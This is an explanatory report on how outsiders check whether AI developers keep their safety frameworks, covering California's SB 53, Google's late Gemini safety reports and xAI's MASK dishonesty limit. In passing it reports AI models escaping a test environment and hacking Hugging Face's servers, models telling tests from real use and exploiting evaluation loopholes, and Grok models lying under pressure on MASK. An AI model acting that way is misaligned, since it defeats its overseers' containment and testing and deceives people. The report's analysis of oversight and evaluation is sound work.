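# How Outsiders Judge Whether AI Developers Follow Their Own Safety Frameworks

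## What developers promise and what outsiders can see

A safety framework is a document that states which dangerous abilities an AI developer will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for such abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks mostly concern severe harms: help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research.

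Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows its safety framework. The company runs most of the tests, scores them and decides what the scores mean. Outsiders rely on public information, such as the system card (the safety report that comes with a model), the release date, comments from outside testers, and occasionally a leak or an accident.

### The parts of a framework

Suppose a company called Larch publishes a framework with a single rule. If a model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, Larch will not release it until only vetted customers can use that skill and Larch's staff monitor their use of it. That ability is the capability threshold, and the vetting and monitoring are the required safeguards. Before each release, Larch will run an evaluation in which the model tries to break into ten practice networks, and three successful break-ins will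 count as reaching the threshold. The decision-maker is a committee of four executives, which reads the results and decides whether the release goes ahead.

Few real frameworks are this definite. Of the twelve that METR compared, only those of xAI and Magic, a small coding company, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. OpenAI describes its thresholds in words. A model reaches its "High" level in biology, for instance, if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a "Critical" one needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

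The frameworks also differ in what they leave out. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing in only seven. Without that last commitment, inadequate testing can make a strong model look weak. The frameworks also differ in how firmly they are worded. OpenAI writes that it does "not deploy" High models until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. xAI outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which is a difficult commitment to break because it doesn't require xAI to use them.

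In practice, the decision-maker works inside the company and suffers if the result is bad. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes this remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Karnofsky adds that he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot easily check.

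### Where the promises come from

The earliest public promises were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and METR counts four more that have joined since. Gallagher points out that the big American developers promised in Seoul to follow their frameworks as well as maintain them.

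Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Measure 4.1 of the code, which METR reprints, requires signatories to define tiers for each large-scale risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and refer to model capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the current model has reached, so a signatory always has another threshold to test against. The measurability requirement is more awkward, because some developers prefer qualitative thresholds. Microsoft defends its own on the ground that they allow flexibility while the science is still developing.

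California went furthest by making adherence a legal duty. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that built it). The legislature left developers to set the thresholds themselves, but the state can hold them to the frameworks they write.

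Several other duties bear on what outsiders get to see:

- With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to fulfil the framework. A system card will do for this.
- The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it took out and why, and keep the original for five years.
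- The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.
- After a material change to the framework, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification.

The good-faith exception covers only statements. As written, the law is violated when a company fails to follow its own framework, even if it meant well. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A watchdog that thinks it has found a breach can only make its case in public or write to the Attorney General. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them.

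SB 53, however, does not provide for an inspector. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would rest on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill included yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, but the final law does not include them.

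### SB 53 in late 2026

California's Office of Emergency Services now accepts developers' reports of critical safety incidents and their periodic summaries of risks from internal use, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the public will get anonymised, aggregated information about incidents in legally required yearly reports.

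The law's first large test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The threshold is high, since a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other qualifying incidents are, roughly, a stolen or altered model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August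 OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, asked California to extend the law to monitoring of models during training and evaluation.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September and said his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which are much older and broader tools than SB 53. Although Bonta has subpoena power, he also claims in the complaint that OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations hide the true extent of its violations, as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking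 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack.

California may soon add the inspectors it originally left out. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of AI auditors. On 18 November he released expert recommendations that go well beyond both. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says they include baseline standards set by the state and independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says they would also require critical incidents to be reported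 within 48 hours instead of 15 days. These were still proposals at the end of November. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists basic questions about California's law that remain unsettled, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. The answers will matter outside California because New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

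### Adherence and adequacy

Whether a company did what its framework says (adherence) is a separate question from whether the framework is any good (adequacy). Larch could follow its rule exactly and still release a dangerous model if ten practice networks were too few to reveal what the model could do. It could also break its promise by skipping the test and still release a model that harms no one.

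People often confuse whether a developer follows its safety framework with whether its practices are safe. A critic who thinks a framework is weak may call every release under it a violation, and a company accused of breaking its commitments may respond that its model is safe.

SB 53 also lets a company lower its risk of a violation by promising less. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already acted on this. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them, and expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the document is easy to comply with. This is a watchdog's reading of Anthropic's motives and deserves some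 caution. But even if Gallagher is wrong about the motives, a clean audit result can mean very little when the framework is weak.

Others see the law's looseness as a merit. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. One can find out whether a company kept its word without settling this dispute about adequacy.

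### What a claim of breach has to show

Suppose Larch releases a model and its system card on 3 March, and the card contains nothing about practice networks. A critic announces that Larch has broken its framework. To prove this, the critic has to establish which version of the framework applied on 3 March, what Larch did, and whether the two conflict.

The text is the easiest to get wrong because companies revise their frameworks. Larch may have replaced its rule on 1 March with one that lets it rely on tests of a similar, older model. A company may also have more than one text in force. If Anthropic departed from its Responsible Scaling Policy but kept to its Frontier Compliance Framework, it would have broken a public promise but, on Gallagher's account of the two documents, not a legally binding one.

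Outsiders have the least evidence about what Larch did. The system card is missing the section, but Larch may have skipped the test, or it may have run it and left out the result. Only skipping the test would breach the promise to test, though leaving out the result might breach a duty to publish.

The wording of the promise also matters. Larch promised to test "before each release", and it may say that 3 March was a preview for a few partners, or that the model was a small update. Either defence could be reasonable. Under SB 53, a company does not "deploy" a model when it gives a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate it. The law also leaves each developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. If the promise allows two honest readings, the critic has found an ambiguity, which may be worth complaining about but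 is less serious than a broken promise.

### The public traces

Most of the evidence for what a developer did falls into one of the following kinds.

| Public trace | What it can show directly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Which tests, results and safeguards the developer reports | Whether the developer ran other tests, and whether the results are right |
| Release dates and product changelogs | When users got a model, and whether the system card came before or after | When testing finished, and how long staff had already used the model |
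| Dated copies of the framework | What the developer promised on a given day, and which words later changed | Whether anyone inside followed it |
| Evaluation partner's statement | What an outside organisation tested, and with what time and access | Everything beyond that access |
| Tests after release | How the public version of the model behaves | How the version that the developer tested behaved |
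| Staffing changes | Who left, or which team closed | Whether other staff took over the work |
| Leaks and whistleblowers' accounts | What one insider saw or one document contains | How typical it was |
| Incidents | That a model did something, or a safeguard failed, at least once | What the developer knew beforehand |
| Court filings and official statements | What a government alleges and how the developer answers | Whether the allegation is true |

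None of these is a record of the company's decisions, so each has to be weighed as evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times as probable it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose companies that skip a test omit its result from the system card nine times in ten, and companies that run the test omit the result three times in ten. A missing result then has a likelihood ratio of three in favour of the claim that the company skipped the test.

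A ratio of three is useful but does not prove much by itself. It also depends on the disclosure rules in force at the time. Before SB 53, a developer could leave out a result for almost any reason. Now a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and flag its redactions, so an unexplained gap is probably somewhat stronger evidence than it would have been in 2024.

### Who reads them

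Not many people do this work regularly.

- The Midas Project logs changes to company safety policies, and what it regards as violations, on a dashboard called Watchtower.
- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades the companies on safety.
- SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how they manage risk.
- METR compares the texts of the frameworks and also tests some models by arrangement with their developers.
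- Specialist reporters follow the incidents and put questions to the companies, while bloggers such as Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, check system cards against the wording of the frameworks.

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to guide. Gallagher cites the same review for the finding that outside assessments of compliance remain limited. This is surely partly because most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, so an outsider who wants to see the test records usually needs the company's permission. They also warn that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Even an assessor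 with full access to the records would still have to ask whether the tests had measured the right thing.

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs because they want the labs to keep working with them. To address this pressure, Newsom's experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself instead of letting each company hire its own, CalMatters reports.

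## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model released before its safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a safety report. It published a short one 22 days later. Critics called the delay a broken promise, and some suspected that Google had not finished testing the model before releasing it. The dates alone prove that the report was late, but they don't establish whether the testing was also late.

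### The timeline

Most of the dates below come from TIME, which first reported the August letter, and from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, the activist group that organised the letter.

| Date | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Google releases the model under the label "experimental" | 0 |
| 2 April | Google tells reporters that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" | 8 |
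| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no report yet because the release is experimental | 9 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card and now calls the model a "preview" | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with results of specific evaluations | 34 |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report | about 90 |
| 29 August | 60 UK parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its Seoul commitments | 157 |

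The June date is the least certain, because *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) says only that a longer report appears to have come out late that month.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, has seven numbered pages, about two of which concern safety. Its only safety figures compare the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated measures. For instance, the rate of text answers that broke Google's content policies fell by 3.6 percentage points, and the tone of refusals improved. The card also lists evaluations under Google's Frontier Safety Framework for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but gives no results. Those results came 12 days later. According to TIME, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking.

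### The pledges and what Google published

Google had promised this kind of reporting at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reprints the main wording, and PauseAI quotes the Seoul clause on assessment before deployment.

| Pledge | What Google did |
|---|---|
| White House: report on major public releases, including "the safety evaluations conducted", with dangerous capabilities where responsible to disclose | Published nothing for 22 days, and no dangerous-capability results for 34 |
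| White House: include "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment" | Mentioned such testing in the first card, without results |
| Seoul: assess a model's risks "before deploying that model" | Said that it had done so |
| Seoul: explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risks | Left them out of the first card, mentioned unnamed testers on 28 April, and named some to TIME in August |

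None of this wording sets a deadline, so Google could argue that a report in April, or even June, kept the promise to publish. That reading is possible, but it would make the pledge almost useless, since a company could wait until everyone had moved on to the next model. A promise to report on each major release more naturally means reporting at the time of release. Still, the late model card more clearly violated the pledge's purpose than its text.

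PauseAI's briefing accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of the commitment to assess risks before deployment, but alleges an explicit violation only of the commitment to explain the role of outsiders. The second charge is stronger. Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, and Google's statement did not address the question. TIME got an answer 142 days after Nolan and Kahn's article. The Seoul pledges allow companies to withhold sensitive commercial information in some circumstances, but it is hard to see how the name of a government testing body would qualify.

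### The "preview" defence

Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, gave Google's main defence on 3 April. According to TIME, she said that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch. She also said that Google had already run safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and would publish its model card at the production launch.

The release was not very limited. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". According to PauseAI, anyone could use it for free from the first day. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) mentions some limits on what users could do with the preview in mid-April, but the release was still public.

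Changing the label from "experimental" to "preview" also meant little. Google ran the benchmarks in its preview card on the experimental version of 25 March, and dated the results to March. It confirmed in a footnote to a later edition of the card that the model it had first called "Preview" was the experimental one. Google was evidently able to write a card for the experimental model, since the preview card described that same model.

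More importantly, the White House pledge covers major public releases that are more powerful than the current state of the art, whatever their label, and Google itself advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The Seoul pledge depends on what counts as "deploying", which leaves more room for argument. If Google had given the model only to 200 outside testers, it could reasonably have said that it had not deployed it yet. SB 53's definition of deployment has a similar exception. But Google DeepMind's later *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists access for "a small number of trusted testers" as an example of a low-risk external deployment. That text did not apply in 2025, but Google would struggle to reconcile it with a claim that releasing a model to hundreds of millions of users was not deployment.

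Doshi's defence makes Google look better on testing but less transparent. If Google had finished its safety tests by 25 March, it had results it could have published, and it chose to hold them back while the public used the model.

### What the delay shows about testing

When the card came out, Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, offered two possible explanations for its lateness and missing results. One was that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before release and still had not finished in mid-April. The other, Kahn and Nolan report, was that Google might have adopted a policy of withholding results until it released a model to all its users.

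Doshi had already described something close to the second explanation. If Google really had such a policy, outsiders can learn almost nothing from the late card about when it tested. A company that always waits for the production launch will publish late whether its tests finished in February or in May, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Without such a policy, lateness would be modest evidence of unfinished testing, because a company with complete results has less reason to wait. TIME notes an earlier delay at OpenAI, which took the same 22 days to publish a safety report for its research tool, Deep Research, in early 2025 and also said it had tested the product rigorously.

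Google has said twice that it tested the model before release. Its statement of 2 April mentions development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the model's development team carry out. The card adds that Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions. Neither document gives a separate date for the dangerous-capability tests. In the 12 days between the card and the fuller results, Google may have still been running those tests, or it may have finished them and been writing them up. Dates for the individual test runs would show which.

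Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, only after the release of 25 March. This is better evidence about Google's procedure than the card's publication date, because it shows when part of the testing took place. Google also had no obvious reason to invent a fact that its critics would use against it. The council can't have considered the institute's findings on this model before it approved the release. If the institute had found a serious problem, Google would have had to fix a product that people were already using.

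The British institute's late access shows that one important outside check came after the release decision it might have informed. Google also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME does not report when they got the model, so some of them may have had it before release. Giving the British institute late access also did not by itself break the Seoul pledge, because companies agreed to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate" and Google's home government is American.

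It also changes how to read Google's reply to the parliamentarians. A spokesperson said that Google's models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. This was true, but it would also have been true if all the outside testing had happened in July, after the model's release.

The parliamentarians, who included the former Defence Secretary Des Browne, signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. They wrote that once anyone on the internet can use a model, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define deployment that way, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say for each model who tested it and when. The last request is the most useful for judging adherence, because outsiders would no longer have to guess from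 publication dates when the tests took place. The letter also says that only a minimal model card had appeared a month after release, which conflates the card published on day 22 with the much fuller update published on day 34. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

### The Deep Think update of February 2026

A similar dispute arose the following year over Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. On 12 February 2026, Google released a "major upgrade" to the Gemini 3 version (9to5Google, 2026). Subscribers to its AI Ultra plan could use it immediately, and selected researchers, engineers and companies could apply for access through Google's API. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, lists benchmark scores but does not mention safety evaluations.

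The upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Gallagher compares this with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which somewhat exaggerates the size of the update because Deep Think was already better than Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) gave the December version's score as 45.1% with code execution. The gain over that version was 39.5 points rather than 53.5, which is still very large for ten weeks.

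The Midas Project, Gallagher's organisation, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

The promise at issue is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, which applied that February. It has three relevant parts:

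- Google DeepMind conducts a risk assessment "for the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model".
- For later versions of a model, it conducts a further assessment if there are "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".
- It need not repeat the steps of an assessment "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate".

The clause does not oblige Google to publish an assessment. The framework's section on disclosure is narrower still. It says Google DeepMind aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level (Google's term for a capability threshold) and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The absence of a public report on 12 February therefore cannot show that Google breached the framework. Google would have breached it only if it had failed to do an assessment the clause required.

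If the upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro, as Google first said, the condition for a further assessment seems to hold. The clause covers any material increase in performance, and Google DeepMind lists reasoning among the abilities it measures to detect one. Google might say that Deep Think was only a mode and not a later version of the model, but that would be a strange way to treat an upgrade that nearly doubled a major score. So Google would have to rely on the exception for earlier assessments that are still appropriate, which it can invoke on its own judgement.

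The judgement looks doubtful, at least for cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold in that area, according to ConductAtlas's summary of the later Gemini 3.1 Pro card. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment, so an old evaluation in which a model reached one is a poor basis for skipping a new evaluation after a large jump in reasoning.

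Google had also been more cautious with earlier versions of Deep Think. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google said it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" before widely releasing the Gemini 2.5 version, which later got its own model card. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* noted that the first Gemini 3 version was still in safety testing when Google launched Gemini 3 Pro.

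### Was it a new model?

On 19 February, seven days after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the upgrade. If so, the public spent that week using a frontier model that Google had not yet announced, and Google was defending the release with an evaluation of its predecessor.

This is an inference, but the evidence supports it. Google's launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, refers to the previous week's Deep Think update and calls 3.1 Pro "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". SiliconANGLE (2026) took this to mean that the core had debuted in Deep Think, and the programmer and blogger Willison thought it sounded as if Deep Think had been the public's first exposure to the 3.1 family. The benchmark scores also support the inference. Sundar Pichai, Google's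 chief executive, gave 3.1 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 as 77.1%, much closer to the upgraded Deep Think's score than to Gemini 3 Pro's.

However, "core intelligence" is a marketing phrase, not a technical description, so Deep Think might have used an earlier training snapshot of 3.1 Pro, or Gemini 3 Pro with some of the same improvements. Only Google can say exactly which model answered users' questions between 12 and 19 February.

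If Gallagher is right, Google's first answer was wrong, either because the spokesperson was misinformed or for some worse reason. The first part of the clause would then apply, and Google would have had to assess the new model regardless of the size of the improvement. It may have done so. Its second answer, about additional evaluations, is consistent with a proper assessment before launch but gives no date. In Version 3.0, Google also promises an assessment "for" the first deployment without stating that it must finish the assessment beforehand.

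The question also matters legally, because SB 53's requirement to publish a risk summary with each new or substantially modified model took effect in January 2026. If the upgraded Deep Think was such a model, a card on 19 February was probably a week late under that law, even though the framework itself requires no card. Gallagher does not make this accusation, which would depend on the same unconfirmed fact about the underlying model.

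Google DeepMind rewrote the clause in version 3.1 of the framework, published on 17 April 2026, 64 days after the Deep Think upgrade. The new text is stricter about timing: a new model must be assessed "prior to" its first external deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk cases such as small groups of trusted testers. It is looser about later versions of a model. A material increase in performance now triggers a full assessment only if Google DeepMind also believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The practical change may be small, because version 3.0 already gave this concern as the reason for reassessing models, and its exception for earlier assessments allowed a similar judgement. But an outsider who sees a benchmark score double can now establish only that the first condition is met, because the second depends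 on what Google DeepMind believes.

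## xAI's Grok models: a numerical limit and a late framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, once set itself a condition that, unlike Google DeepMind's, anyone could check by comparing two numbers. In the framework it published on 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a criterion for deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether models lie under pressure. Eight days later it launched a coding model with a rate of 71.9%.

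### The missed deadline

In its first draft framework, dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) promised an updated version "within three months". It missed the 10 May deadline, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025) reported, and published the finished framework 102 days late. Gallagher puts the delay at six months, which is correct only when counting from the February draft.

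xAI expected the draft to apply only to models "not currently in development". Grok 4 had been in training since about September 2024, according to the training dates in xAI's December framework (xAI, 2025). The draft therefore did not cover Grok 4, and xAI can't have broken its rules by releasing the model.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the date given in AI Tools Directory's *Grok 4*, without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the gap eight days later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release and the same day as the framework. Grok 4's dishonesty rate was 43%, so xAI probably knew when it published the 50% limit that its main model already passed.

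### How MASK tells lying from error

A model that says something false may be lying, or it may simply be wrong. MASK separates the two by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. The test has three steps, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025):

1. The tester puts the model in a scenario that gives it an incentive to lie, and records its answer.
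2. The tester asks about the same matter in a separate scenario, to find out what the model believes.
3. The tester checks whether the answer and the belief agree.

Suppose a model plays a salesman for a fridge manufacturer, and a customer asks whether the company has ever recalled a fridge. The model says no. If it says in the second scenario that there was a recall, it lied to the customer. If it again says there was no recall, its answer counts as a mistake rather than a lie. If its answers in the second scenario keep changing, it has no consistent belief to contradict, so its answer to the customer does not count as a lie either.

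The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A rate of 49% means that the model lied on about half of a set of questions written to elicit lies, not that it lies in half of its ordinary conversations.

### Grok Code Fast 1

Unusually, xAI published the failing score of 71.9% itself, in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August. It launched the model on 28 August, according to TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1*, which reproduces xAI's post.

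xAI also gave its defence in the card. It wrote that it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". Gallagher summarises this as a claim that the limit did not apply, which goes further than xAI did. xAI does not mention the limit anywhere in the card. It explains why the score did not worry it, but not why it could deploy a model that had failed a criterion for deployment.

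The explanation is also weak. In the same card, xAI says it repeated most of its Grok 4 tests on this model because people can use it for general chat. If coding was the use that mattered, xAI tested the model in the wrong setup, because it ran MASK without the agentic harness (the software that lets a model read files and run code) that programmers would use. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent.

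The limit contains no exception for coding models. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit is "not conditional on capabilities or use case". But a clause at the end of the framework might allow an exception. For "a particular modality and/or type of release", xAI considers it conceivable that the benefits of deployment outweigh the risks that one benchmark identifies. A coding model might be such a type of release.

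However, the clause's only example is releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills to trusted parties for defensive use. xAI offered Grok Code Fast 1 free to users of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and several other coding tools, and it did not claim in the card to have weighed benefits against risks. xAI clearly exceeded its limit, and although the clause might have excused this, xAI gave a different excuse.

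The first release may have come before the framework. xAI says in its launch post that it had quietly released the model the previous week under the codename "sonic" and had since deployed several new versions. It ran MASK on the final version and published no scores for the others.

Gallagher does not mention Grok 4 Fast. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, describes a model that reasons nearly as well as Grok 4 and can also skip reasoning to answer faster. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, gives the model's dishonesty rate as 47% with reasoning and 63% without. If Microsoft's figures are right, the model exceeded the limit by 13 percentage points when it skipped reasoning. That would be harder to excuse, because xAI could not say that it had built this model only for coding.

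### The margin of error around 49%

Grok 4.1 Thinking, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers, had a dishonesty rate of 49% in November 2025. (Gallagher mistakenly calls this an honesty rate.) It passed by one point, which is too small a margin to show that the model lies less than half the time.

xAI says that MASK has 1,000 questions. These are a sample of all the questions one could write to tempt a model into lying, and a different 1,000 would give a slightly different score. If *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Grok 4.1 Thinking this is

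√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on each side, which comes to 3.1 points. The table shows the same calculation for the other scores, assuming that xAI used 1,000 questions each time.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | 40–46% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | 69–75% |
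| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | 44–50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | 60–66% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% | 46–52% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% | 43–49% |

A model that lied exactly half the time would score 49% or less about one time in four. But Grok Code Fast 1's score is about 14 standard errors above the limit, so chance cannot explain the excess.

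This does not mean xAI violated its framework with Grok 4.1 Thinking, because it promised a rate below one in two "on MASK" and reported one. But xAI would have needed a score of about 47% or lower to be 95% confident that a model lies less than half the time, and its framework did not account for this uncertainty.

When a limit has no margin, a developer can also improve its chances of passing by repeating the test. A model that averages exactly 50% has about an even chance of passing on any one run, and about seven chances in eight of passing at least one of three runs. xAI does not say how many times it ran the test, so outsiders could not tell if it had picked a favourable run, though nothing suggests that it did.

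The six-point increase since Grok 4 is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real. It is better evidence about the model than the fact that the model passed. xAI nevertheless writes in the card that honesty training "drops the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies", presumably compared with the same model without that training.

### What else the score leaves open

xAI ran the test itself, and it has made mistakes in its evaluations before. In the Grok 4.1 card, it disclosed that the refusal results in earlier cards covered only English prompts, although the dataset has six languages. It also corrected the MASK results in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after the card's date. It is to xAI's credit that it published these corrections, but a correction of one point would have put Grok 4.1 Thinking at the limit.

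Anyone can run MASK on a Grok model through xAI's API, because the questions are public. But to reproduce xAI's score, they would also need the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the prompt it uses in its own products, and according to its framework, it uses system prompts to tell its models not to deceive people. The model that scored 49% had therefore probably been instructed to be honest. A business that writes its own system prompt might get a different rate.

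xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a much lower dishonesty rate on MASK, 27%, and suggests that the improvement may come from better instruction-following. In an internal audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 32% of the time when the system prompt encouraged it, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes this increase to better instruction-following too, so the same trait can make a model look more honest on MASK and make it easier to misuse.

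The 27% is also hard to compare with earlier scores, because xAI used a "modified version" of MASK and does not explain what it changed. xAI gives no score for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, saying that the test interferes with the instructions for the individual agents.

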